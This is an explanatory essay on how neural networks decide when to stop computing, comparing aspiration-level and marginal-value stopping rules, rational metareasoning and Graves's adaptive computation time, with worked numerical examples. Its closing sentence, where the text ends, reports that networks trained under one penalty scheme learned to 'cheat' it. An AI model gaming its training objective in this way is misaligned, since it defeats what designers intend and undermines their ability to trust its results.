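# Learned halting and adaptive computation time in neural networks

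## Two rules for deciding when to stop computing

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most networks do the same number of these operations on every input of a given size, however easy or hard it is. In some networks, though, the state of the computation determines how long it runs. A small extra output may give a probability of stopping, the run may end once the network's confidence in its answer is high enough, or a language model may end its reasoning and start its reply. In all these cases, the network halts, meaning that it stops computing and gives the answer it has at that moment.

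A network that halts on its own follows some stopping rule, even if nobody wrote it down. It might stop as soon as its answer is good enough, or only when more computation would no longer improve the answer enough to justify it. Economists have argued over these two rules since the 1950s, for people selling houses and buying used cars, and much of what they worked out also applies to neural networks.

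### How a network comes to spend more or less

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by stored numbers called weights and passes on the result. Once the designer has chosen the number of layers and their widths, the amount of arithmetic is fixed. A photograph of a blank wall goes through every layer once and requires as many multiplications as a photograph of a crowded street at the same resolution.

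Training finds the network's weights. It usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, guided by the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on a training example. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A perfect answer has a loss of zero, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 74 percent, and a loss of 5.0 to less than one percent. The training objective is the quantity that training reduces, usually the average loss over many examples, sometimes with extra terms that the designer adds, such as a penalty for computation. (In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, which training increases.) Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs, with the weights fixed. The network doesn't receive the right answer during inference, so it can at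 most estimate its loss.

Problems differ in how much computation they need, so a fixed amount suits them poorly. Graves (2016) opens *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* with the example of Fermat, who wrote in a margin a conjecture that took three and a half centuries to prove. Graves points out that the experimenter nevertheless has to decide in advance how much computation each input gets. Making every network very deep gives hard inputs enough computation but gives easy inputs far too much. The alternative is to let the amount vary, which can be done in three ways.

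One way to vary the amount of computation is to change the number of layers the input passes through. This matters most for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer updates a list of numbers for each token, using the lists for other tokens as well. A designer can take the answer from an intermediate layer, or send the numbers through the same block of layers repeatedly and vary the number of repetitions.

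Recurrent networks offer another way to vary the amount of computation. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights at each step, and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. It normally updates the state once per element. Graves let the network update its state several times before reading the next element, so a difficult element could get ten updates and a trivial one a single update.

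The third way is to write more text. Each token a language model produces requires another pass through its layers, so a model that writes two hundred tokens before its answer computes far more than one that answers at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write this extra text before answering. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the final answer, which yields long chains of reasoning before each response.

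In all these cases, the network computes in steps (layers, loops, updates or tokens), and an experimenter can usually get an answer from it after any step. These two properties are enough to apply either of the two stopping rules.

### Good enough, or no longer worth it

In 1934 and 1935, Herbert Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they constantly quarrelled about how much money should go to physical upkeep and how much to play supervision. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they didn't use the textbook method of comparing what one more dollar would bring in each use because nobody had a way to measure it.

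Simon proposed that people instead start from an aspiration level, a standard that separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in 1955, gives the example of a house seller who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. Any sensible seller would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, though both are acceptable, but Simon pointed out that offers may come one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Such a seller can take the first acceptable offer. Simon later used the name satisficing for choosing the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions where looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player, meant about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and he had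 to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play.

For a network, let $L_n$ be the loss of the answer it would give after step $n$, and $\hat L_n$ its estimate of that loss. The aspiration-level rule, with a level $a$, stops at

$$N_{\text{asp}} = \min\{\, n : \hat L_n \le a \,\},$$

the first step at which the estimated loss is down to $a$. Nothing in the formula refers to the cost of a step or to what the next step might achieve.

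The rival rule is the one the Milwaukee managers were unable to apply. George Stigler, writing in 1961 about the purchase of a second-hand car, had the buyer go on searching until the cost of more search equals its marginal return. Let $c$ be the price of computation, the amount that each further step costs in the same units as the loss. The marginal-value rule stops at

$$N_{\text{mar}} = \min\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_n[\,L_n - L_{n+1}\,] \le c \,\},$$

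where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation given everything computed up to step $n$. The network stops at the first step after which the expected improvement no longer covers the price. (As written, the rule looks one step ahead. That is enough when each step helps less than the one before, but it can stop too early when a long flat stretch comes before a sudden gain.) How good the answer already is does not enter into it.

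The aspiration-level rule requires judging the present answer, while the marginal-value rule requires forecasting how good the next one will be and deciding how much improvement would justify computing it. Simon thought the forecast was too much to ask of people, because estimating the marginal costs and returns of search would require them to master a situation that was already too complicated for them. It may not be too much to ask of a network, which could learn to forecast from training on millions of inputs where its answers improve or fail to improve from step to step.

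The two rules are also closer than they appear from their formulas. Simon thought the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, and he allowed that in the long run an adapting level might lead to the same choices as optimization that includes search costs. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing* that the optimal policy in many search problems is itself a fixed threshold, so a threshold inside a network does not prove that the network satisfices.

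The difference matters because people who argue that hard optimization of a flawed objective ends badly are thinking of a system that keeps optimizing as long as it can gain anything. A network that follows the marginal-value rule fits that description, and it will compute for longer whenever the penalty on computation falls. A network that stops when its answer is good enough does not, at least in how much it computes.

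### Three inputs, worked through

Suppose a network receives an easy input, a hard one, and one that is pure noise, with no pattern to find. Suppose also that its estimates are perfect, so each rule works as well as it can. The table gives the loss after each step and the step at which each rule stops.

| Input | Loss after each step | Aspiration level 0.3 | Price 0.15 per step | Price 0.30 per step |
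|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25, 0.05, 0.04 | step 1 | step 2 | step 1 |
| Hard | 2.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.09 | step 3 | step 4 | step 3 |
| Noise | 5.0 at every step | never | step 1 | step 1 |

The aspiration column follows from the losses. The loss is below 0.3 after one step for the easy input, reaches 0.3 at the third step for the hard input, and stays at 5.0 for the noise however long the network runs.

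Under the marginal-value rule, the network continues only while the next step would reduce the loss by more than the penalty of 0.15. On the easy input, the second step reduces the loss by 0.20 and the third by only 0.01, so the network stops after the second. On the hard input, steps 2 to 5 give reductions of 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, so it stops after step 4. On the noise, more steps give no improvement, so it stops as soon as it has an answer. At this penalty, the marginal-value rule runs longer than the other rule on both solvable inputs and stops earlier on the noise.

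If the penalty per step rises to 0.30, it exceeds both the gain of 0.20 on the easy input and the final gain of 0.20 on the hard one. Computation then stops at step 1 on the easy input and step 3 on the hard one, just as it does under the aspiration-level rule. Any penalty above 0.20 and below 0.50 gives the same result. An observer who saw only easy and hard inputs, all run at one penalty, could not tell which rule the network was using. Finding that it spends more steps on harder inputs would not help, because both rules produce that pattern.

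Economists had the same problem. Simon cites Gary Becker's demonstration that many decision rules besides maximizing, some of them quite irrational, produce downward-sloping demand curves, which people had long taken as support for the theory that consumers maximize. Artinger and colleagues conclude that finding out whether someone uses an aspiration level requires studying the search process as well as the final choices. They describe an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to indicate their preferred option at every moment of the search, so the experimenters could see how good each person's best find was when they stopped. This is much easier with a network, because the experimenter can often record its answer after every step and run it past the point where it stopped to see what it missed.

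Even so, one needs cases where the rules come apart. The example has four.

The two rules disagree when an answer is good enough but another step would improve it by more than the penalty for that step. This happens on the easy input when the penalty is 0.15 per step. After one step, the loss is 0.25, which meets the standard, and a second step would reduce it by 0.20. A network using the aspiration-level rule stops after the first step, while one using the marginal-value rule takes the second.

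On noise, which no computation can help, the aspiration-level rule never stops and the marginal-value rule stops at step 1. In practice, designers cap the number of steps, so the aspiration-level rule runs until it reaches the cap. Simon's searcher would also lower the standard after enough failures. In the version that Artinger and colleagues set out, the level drops by some amount whenever nothing has met it within a fixed period. In either case, a long run on a hopeless input is the sign of an aspiration level. To stop at step 1 under the marginal-value rule, the network must recognize the noise as noise. If it could only check whether the last step had helped, it would stop at step 2.

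Changing the computation penalty can help distinguish the two rules. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.15 moves the marginal-value stops from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4 but leaves the aspiration-level stops unchanged. However, an aspiration-level rule can also adapt to its surroundings. Artinger and colleagues report a study of used-car dealers who follow such a rule, starting with a high price and lowering it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers with more competitors wait less time before each cut. Retraining a network with a new penalty can similarly give it a new fixed level, so a shift in the stops after retraining is weak evidence of which rule it uses. To find out, the experimenter has to give the network the new penalty as an input while keeping its weights fixed.

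Doubling the loss from a wrong answer also doubles the gain from each further step. The gains become 0.40 and 0.02 on the easy input, and 2.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.02 on the hard one. At a price of 0.30, the marginal-value rule then stops at steps 2, 4 and 1, as it did when the price was halved. An aspiration-level rule that requires a certain probability of being right stops where it did before. But if the rule instead requires an expected loss of at most 0.3, it also stops at steps 2 and 4, because the doubled losses are 0.5 and 0.1 after the first two steps of the easy input, and 4.0, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 after the first four steps of the hard one. If a network represents the higher stakes and still stops where it did before, that is evidence against the marginal-value rule. Working longer would be consistent with either rule.

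### Where a stopping rule can sit

So far, "the rule" has meant the one the network follows at inference. The training objective can also define a rule, which is the stopping pattern that scores best, and the designer can set another by choosing penalties on computation, caps and thresholds by hand. These rules may differ, even within one system.

Graves's network shows how the two rules differ. He gave it a halting unit, a small trained output that reads the network's state after each update and produces a number between 0 and 1. He set a penalty per step and a maximum number of steps, usually 100, by hand. The network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the penalty, and he trained networks with a range of values for each experiment. The training objective was the prediction loss plus roughly the penalty times the number of steps. Graves writes that without a penalty the network tends to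 compute for as long as it can on each input, as one would expect when any gain at all justifies another step. The objective therefore rewards something close to the marginal-value rule.

At inference, the network adds up the halting unit's outputs and stops when the sum reaches 0.99. This calculation includes no explicit forecast and no penalty on computation, so doubling the penalty after training would not change when the network stops. The threshold is not an aspiration level in Simon's sense either, because nothing forces the halting unit to measure how good the answer is. Its output reflects whatever was useful during training. It may have learned to fire when the answer is good or when another step would not help, and on ordinary inputs the two can coincide.

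De Sabbata and colleagues put a price on reasoning tokens instead. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a chain of reasoning $z$ earns the reward

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, with the reasoning and without it, $l(z)$ is the length of the chain in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the price. If the last twenty tokens of a chain add less to the log-probability than they cost, the same chain without them scores higher. During training the model writes four chains for each question, and the procedure keeps those that score above the average for that question and trains the model to produce more like them. The standard is again the marginal-value rule, this time with a definite formula. But the formula contains the correct answer, which nobody has at inference. The trained model cannot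 evaluate its own reward as it writes. It produces one likely token after another until it comes to its answer, and its stopping rule, if that is the right name for it, is a habit left over from the chains that scored well.

The reverse mismatch is also possible. A designer can take a network trained with no penalty on computation and no halting unit, read its answer after every layer, and stop once the network assigns 90 percent probability to one answer. This system explicitly uses an aspiration-level rule at inference, even though the network learned nothing about when to stop.

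## The value of computation as a standard for stopping

The marginal-value rule requires an estimate of how much the next computation is likely to help. Researchers in artificial intelligence defined this quantity long before Graves trained networks to halt. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search by how much each step was expected to improve the final move. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, used the expected value of computation to decide how much effort a program should put into a high-stakes medical problem before acting. Much of the later work starts from Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The approach is called rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning is worth the computation it takes.

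### What a computation is worth

At any moment a program has a belief state, $b$, which determines how much utility it expects from each action $a$ open to it. (Utility measures how good an outcome is. For a network, the actions are the answers it could give, and the utility of an answer is its loss with the sign reversed.) A computation $c$ replaces $b$ with a new belief state $b'$, which the program can't know in advance, since otherwise it would have no need to compute. The value of computation, in the notation of De Sabbata and colleagues, whose reward for reasoning tokens is based on it, is

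$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b' \mid c}\big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b']\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The first term is the utility of the action that will look best after the computation, averaged over the possible results. The second is the utility of the action that looks best now. The program carries out the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and recalculates the values. Once no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

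Suppose a program must choose between a safe option worth exactly 0.5 and a risky one equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The risky option is worth 0.5 on average, so without computing, the program's expected utility is 0.5 whichever it picks. Now suppose a computation would reveal exactly what the risky option is worth. Half the time the result is below 0.5 and the program takes the safe option. The other half of the time it takes the risky option, which is then worth 0.75 on average. Its expected utility rises to 0.625, so the computation is worth 0.125 before subtracting the utility lost by running it. The program should compute if that loss is 0.01, but choose without computing if it is 0.2.

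Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the gain from examining an alternative as

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx,$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of the current best option and $p$ is the probability density of the alternative's value after the computation. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p(x) = 1$ between 0 and 1, the integral is 0.125. Results below $\alpha$ contribute nothing because they leave the choice as it was.

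Changing the safe option's value shows that the quality of the current choice has little to do with whether computing is worthwhile. If the safe option is worth 0.9, the computation adds only 0.005, because the risky option rarely beats it. If the safe option is worth 0.1, the computation again adds only 0.005, because the program would pick the risky option anyway and would rarely switch. At a cost of 0.01, the program stops at once in both cases, although its best option is worth 0.9 in the first and an expected 0.5 in the second. When the safe option is worth 0.5, the program computes, even though its best option is again worth 0.5. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves more generally that for any state of the computation there is an interval such that computing is worthwhile only if the known alternative's value lies inside it. In the example, at a cost of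 0.01, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.86.

If a network only has to name an answer, a further step has value only if it might change that answer. If the loss depends on the probability the network reports, as logarithmic loss does, that probability is part of the action, so raising it from 60 to 95 percent on the same correct answer is also an improvement.

### Looking one step ahead

Like the marginal-value rule as written in the previous section, the formula above values a computation as if the program would stop immediately afterwards. This is the myopic, or single-step, approximation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines the full value as the improvement from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for every computation performed.

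The difference can be large. Suppose the safe option still yields 0.5, and the risky option yields 1 if two hidden bits differ and 0 if they match. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the program initially expects 0.5 from either option. Looking at either bit alone gains nothing, because the other bit is still equally likely to match or differ, which leaves the risky option worth 0.5 on average. After looking at both bits, the program knows exactly what the risky option yields. Half the time it gets 1, and otherwise it takes the safe 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Looking at both bits is therefore worth 0.25, but looking at either alone is worth nothing, so a myopic program stops at once if looking carries any penalty.

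When a problem takes several steps, the first half of the calculation may leave every candidate answer as likely as before. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, while two or more might be.

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy would compute whenever the myopic policy would, so a myopic program may stop too early but never too late. They also show that stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to. The two-bit problem does not meet this condition because, once the program has seen one bit, seeing the other is worth 0.25.

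The approximation can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call it untenable in general, but their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining far fewer positions. Russell's refined version of 1990 won six games to two against an alpha-beta program searching six moves ahead, and examined 76,371 positions compared with its opponent's total of about 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength, but the sixtyfold difference in computation is unlikely to be due to luck.

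### Planning the whole computation

To look further ahead, Hay and colleagues treat the computation itself as a sequence of decisions. Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Here the state is the list of results so far. In each state the program can carry out one of the available computations, which costs $c$, or stop and receive the expected utility of the option that then looks best. The value of a policy is

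$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of computations before stopping, $S_N$ is the state at that point and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ in that state.

When the number of steps is limited, one can solve such a problem by working backwards from the last step. Suppose computing each of the two bits subtracts 0.05 from the program's payoff. With both bits, the program gets 0.75 on average before deductions. With one bit, it would get 0.5 if it stopped. Computing the second raises this to 0.75 for a deduction of 0.05, so it should continue. At the start, it can stop with 0.5 or compute both bits and expect 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so it should begin. The myopic program never begins, and so loses 0.15 on average.

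In this model, an optimal program performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the penalty $c$ for each computation. Some problems also have a fixed upper limit. Suppose one option is known to succeed half the time, the other has an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each computation simulates the second option once. Hay and colleagues show that the optimal policy then runs at most $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, which is 22 when $c = 0.01$.

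Other problems have no such cap. If the unknown success rate is either one third or two thirds, successes and failures cancel, so after equal numbers of each the program is back where it started. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, however many simulations the program has already run. An optimal program can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, although it stops eventually with probability one. This complicates the test with noise in the previous section, because a long run on one input points to an aspiration level only if the evidence had stopped changing, not if it kept returning to a tie.

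A related line of work concerns anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they stop and usually improve it with more time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, decide when to stop one. The designer first runs the algorithm many times to measure how quality tends to change from one moment to the next. If $U(q,t)$ is the utility of an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$, which falls as time passes, the best stopping rule satisfies

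$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q)\, V(q', t+1)\Big\}.$$

The program stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. Because the second term contains $V$ and not just $U$, it accounts for possible steps after the next one. Monitoring is most useful when progress varies from run to run, because the program can then end stalled runs early. Monitoring also takes time, and the method of Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) accounts for both that time and how accurately the monitor estimates the quality of the current answer.

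### Learning the value from experience

These methods need a model of how computation changes beliefs, which nobody has for a large network. Hansen and Cohen (1992) had already pointed out in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* that a program without a model of its task can learn the optimal monitoring rule by trial and error, and that this is the same rule it would calculate if it had a model.

Callaway and colleagues learn an approximation to the value of computation. Before costs, the true value lies between the myopic value and the value of perfect information (0 and 0.25 in the two-bit problem). Their method takes a weighted average of the two, sometimes adding the value of perfect information about just the relevant unknowns, and subtracts a weighted cost. It then searches for the weights that yield the highest return over many simulated decisions.

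One test by Callaway and colleagues concerns only when to stop. The program must predict which of two outcomes will happen, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before predicting, it can take up to 29 noisy observations, each of which subtracts a fixed penalty from its score. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so they could compare the learned policy with the optimal one. The learned policy scored at most 5.19 percent lower. The gap was largest at the smallest penalty, 0.001 per observation, and was not significant at penalties above 0.0025. Where the optimal policy took more than one observation, the learned policy scored 20.3 percent higher on average than the myopic one.

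When Callaway and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the exact values, the value of perfect information received more weight than the myopic value at a penalty per step of 0.001, but no weight at 0.1. When the penalty is high, few steps are worth taking, so looking one step ahead is enough. Myopia does the most harm when the penalty is low. In a problem with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that lowering the penalty further barely improved the myopic policy's results, because the policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

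Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a neural network to decide when to stop simulating and act. The task was to steer a spaceship among up to five planets to a target by firing its thrusters once. One part of the system proposed a firing, and another, a model of the physics, predicted where the ship would end up. A third part, the manager, used the attempts so far to decide whether to simulate another or fire. They trained the manager with reinforcement learning to minimize the ship's final distance from the target plus a penalty for each simulation, with at most ten simulations per scene.

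Hamrick and colleagues also trained systems that always ran a fixed number of simulations. The manager ran more simulations on harder scenes and fewer as the penalty per simulation rose. At each penalty, its average was close to the fixed number that gave the lowest total loss. Its total loss was 11 percent below that of the best fixed number with a learned physics model and 15 percent below with a perfect simulator (both medians across penalties). A manager that also had to choose between a good model and a crude one did much worse, with only 9 percent of the trained versions beating the best fixed number. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a term in the training objective that rewarded randomness, which led to needless simulations when the penalty was high.

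These results show that training a network with a penalty on computation can bring it close to the best amount of computation for that penalty, but they don't show how the manager decides when to stop. A separate version was trained for each penalty, and each could have learned its own standard for a good enough firing. One finding suggests this. When the penalty was close to zero, the manager still did better than every fixed number of simulations, which Hamrick and colleagues take as a sign that it helps to stop once a good solution turns up. The system fires whatever it proposed last, so continuing could replace a good firing with a worse one.

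### A threshold that moves with the price

A stopping level can come out of the marginal-value calculation itself. Take a seller who pays $c$ for each new offer, draws offers from a known distribution and can always go back to the best one so far. (Economists call this search with recall.) If the best offer so far is $x$, another draw brings an expected improvement of $\mathbb{E}[\max(X - x, 0)]$. The seller should stop once $x$ reaches the level $z$ at which

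$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)] = c.$$

The myopic calculation is enough here because, as Hay and colleagues explain, the best offer so far can't fall. Once another draw isn't worth making, no later draw will be either.

For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected excess over $z$ is $(1-z)^2/2$. Setting this equal to the cost $c$ of seeing another offer gives $z = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$. The seller should accept any offer of at least 0.8 when $c$ is 0.02, and at least 0.6 when $c$ is 0.08. To an observer, this seller looks just like Simon's house seller. The table compares the optimal level with a level fixed at 0.8. The net return is the average accepted offer minus the average search cost.

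| Price per draw | Optimal level | Average draws | Net return | Net return with level fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.02, the two sellers behave identically. At any other price, the seller with the fixed level earns less on average. The optimal level also depends on the range of offers. If offers ran only from 0 to 0.5, it would fall to about 0.36 at a price of 0.02, and a seller who insisted on 0.8 would never stop.

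A network that halts at a fixed confidence may have learned the confidence level that was optimal for its training data and the penalty on computation used in training. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers could calculate optimal aspiration levels for certain problems.

### Scoring a network that halts

The standard also gives a way to measure how well a network halts. Hay and colleagues score a policy by its regret, the utility of the best option minus that of the chosen one, plus the cost of all the computing. For a network whose answer the experimenter can record after every step, a more direct comparison is with the best place it could have stopped. If the network stops after step $N$, its regret is

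$$(L_N + cN) - \min_n\,(L_n + cn),$$

where $L_n$ is again the loss after step $n$.

The hard input from the previous section has losses of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.09 after steps 1 to 5. With a penalty of 0.15 per step, the totals are 2.15, 1.10, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.84, so the best stopping point is step 4. A network with an aspiration level of 0.3 stops at step 3 and has a regret of 0.05. On the easy input it also stops one step too soon, with the same regret. On the noise, with a cap of ten steps, it runs nine useless steps and has a regret of 1.35.

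This measure uses hindsight, so even a perfect halter will usually have some regret. A seller who pays 0.02 per draw is right to accept 0.85, but if the next offer would have been 0.99, the regret is at least 0.12. A second comparison that doesn't depend on luck is therefore useful. Callaway and colleagues could use the optimal policy because they had solved the problem exactly. Hamrick and colleagues used the best fixed number of steps, which anyone can measure but which is much easier to beat, since a network can do so just by distinguishing easy inputs from hard ones.

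Low regret at one price can't identify the rule either, as the seller with a level of 0.8 shows.

### Where the standard breaks down

Applying this standard requires knowing how much a further computation must improve a decision to be worth running. Hay and colleagues faced this problem in the game of Go. Their program could save unused simulations for later moves, so a simulation was worth running only if it would help the current move more than a later one. They thought it unclear whether anyone could estimate the later benefit accurately, so they tuned the threshold for winning, trying a range of values and playing 1,000 games on a small board at each setting. With a threshold of one millionth and 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64 percent of its games against one that used UCT, the standard method of allocating simulations.

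The value of computation also depends on the program's own probability estimates. An overconfident network underestimates the chance that further computation will change its answer, so it stops too early even if it applies the stopping rule perfectly to those estimates.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. On the hard input, the marginal-value rule beats the aspiration level by 0.05. If forecasting the next improvement subtracts 0.02 more per step than judging the current answer, the four forecasts subtract an extra 0.08, and the aspiration level does better. A program could first work out whether a forecast is worth making, but that calculation takes computation too, and so does deciding whether to do it. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem.

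They avoid the regress by looking for the program that does best overall on a given machine in a given environment, counting all the time it takes, rather than requiring the best computation at each moment. They call such a program bounded optimal. Training a network with a penalty on computation is roughly this kind of search, and the designer does it once, before anyone uses the network. But the best program need not contain any estimate of the value of computation. For a seller who will always pay 0.02 per draw, comparing each offer with a stored 0.8 gives the same decisions as working out the integral every time, and takes less computation. If the price rose to 0.08, though, the seller using the stored number would do worse.

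## Adaptive computation time, a halting unit trained against a price per step

A network using Graves's adaptive computation time (ACT) decides when to stop without calculating what another step is worth. Training sets the weights of its halting unit under a fixed penalty per step. Working through the method by hand shows which comparison those weights come from.

### From halting values to an answer

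Consider the updates that the network makes for one element of a sequence. The input stays the same throughout, except for a flag that marks the first update and so distinguishes a new element from a repeated one. After update $n$ the network has a state $s_n$, from which it computes a provisional output $y_n$ and a halting value

$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h),$$

where $W_h$ and $b_h$ are the halting unit's trained weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first update where the total reaches $1-\epsilon$:

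$$N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_n \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without this small allowance the network could never stop after a single update, because $\sigma$ never quite reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights. Each update before the last has weight $h_n$, and the last has whatever remains of 1, called the remainder:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n.$$

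The network's answer is the weighted average of all the provisional outputs. The state it carries to the next element is the average of the states, using the same weights. The table traces one input with invented values. The outputs are log-odds in favour of the correct answer, so 0 means a probability of 50 percent and 3 means about 95 percent.

| Update | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output |
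|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3 |

The running total passes 0.99 at the fourth update, so $N = 4$ and $R = 0.2$. The averaged output is 1.3, which gives the correct answer a probability of 79 percent and a loss of 0.24. The fourth output alone would have had a loss of 0.05, so averaging in the earlier outputs increases the loss here.

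Graves could have drawn the stopping step at random instead, using the weights as probabilities. He preferred the average because random draws add noise to training, and the noise builds up when each halting decision affects the later ones. Averaging assumes that a point halfway between two states has a meaning halfway between theirs, which he thought was roughly true of neural networks. He also expected nearly all the weight to settle on one update by the end of training anyway.

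The ponder cost of an element is $N + R$, which is 4.2 in the example. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus the ponder costs of all the elements $t$, multiplied by the time penalty $\tau$:

$$\hat L = L + \tau \sum_t (N_t + R_t).$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the ponder cost adds 0.042 to the loss in the example.

The ponder cost includes the remainder $R$ because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. $N$ is a whole number, so a tiny change in a halting value usually leaves it unchanged, while $R$ responds to every change. If the third halting value rises from 0.4 towards 0.59, the ponder cost falls from 4.2 towards 4.01. At 0.59 the total reaches 0.99 one update earlier, so $N$ falls to 3, $R$ becomes 0.6, and the ponder cost drops to 3.6. Training ignores these jumps by treating $N$ as a constant.

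### What the gradient compares

Training moves each halting value in the direction that lowers $\hat L$. Substituting the definition of $R$ into the weighted average gives

$$y = y_N + \sum_{n<N} h_n\,(y_n - y_N).$$

Raising $h_n$ therefore moves weight from the last update back to update $n$, and the output shifts in proportion to $y_n - y_N$. The carried state shifts in the same way. The remainder, and with it the ponder cost, falls by exactly as much as $h_n$ rises. For every update before the last, the gradient is

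$$\frac{\partial \hat L}{\partial h_n} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N)}_{G_n} \;-\; \tau.$$

$G_n$ is the rate at which the prediction loss rises as weight moves from the last update to update $n$. Training raises $h_n$ when $G_n$ is smaller than $\tau$ and lowers it when $G_n$ is larger.

In the example, $G_3$ is 0.21, far above the penalty of 0.01, so training lowers the third halting value and gives the fourth update more weight. If the third output had been 2.98 instead of 2, $G_3$ would have been about 0.003, and training would raise the third halting value until the network stopped after three updates.

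The objective compares the gain from another update with the penalty $\tau$, without requiring any particular level of quality. If the third and fourth outputs both gave the correct answer a probability of 55 percent, $G_3$ would be zero and training would still push towards stopping at the third. Quality matters only because it limits the remaining gain. Logarithmic loss cannot fall below zero, so if an answer's loss is already smaller than $\tau$, another update cannot reduce it enough to outweigh the penalty. Good answers therefore tend to end the computation, which makes the objective resemble an aspiration level on inputs that the network can solve.

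The gradient also supports Graves's remark that a network without a penalty tends to compute for as long as it can. He tested penalties from 0.0001 to 1, but not zero. Even at the lowest penalties, the trained networks stopped far below the cap on updates.

The gradient accounts for only part of the saving from stopping early. Suppose updates 3 to 9 all produce the same output, and update 10 then lowers the loss by $2\tau$. Stopping at update 3 would save seven updates, reducing the time penalty by $7\tau$, and add only $2\tau$ to the loss, so it would lower the overall objective. But with $N$ held constant, the gradient includes a saving of only $\tau$ for a full unit of weight moved to an earlier update. Since $G_n$ is about $2\tau$ for each of updates 3 to 9, training lowers their halting values and the network keeps running all ten. ACT's gradient compares earlier updates with the last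 one and can leave a network stopping too late, whereas a program that looks only one step ahead can stop too early when the gains come late, as in the two-bit problem.

### How networks avoided a different price

Charging for $N + R$ may seem clumsy when the halting values could simply define an expected number of steps. In that version, $h_n$ is the probability of stopping at update $n$ if the network has not stopped before, so the weight of update $n$ is

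$$p_n = h_n \prod_{m<n} (1 - h_m),$$

and the penalty applies to $\sum_n n\,p_n$. Graves reports in a footnote that networks trained this way learned to "cheat".

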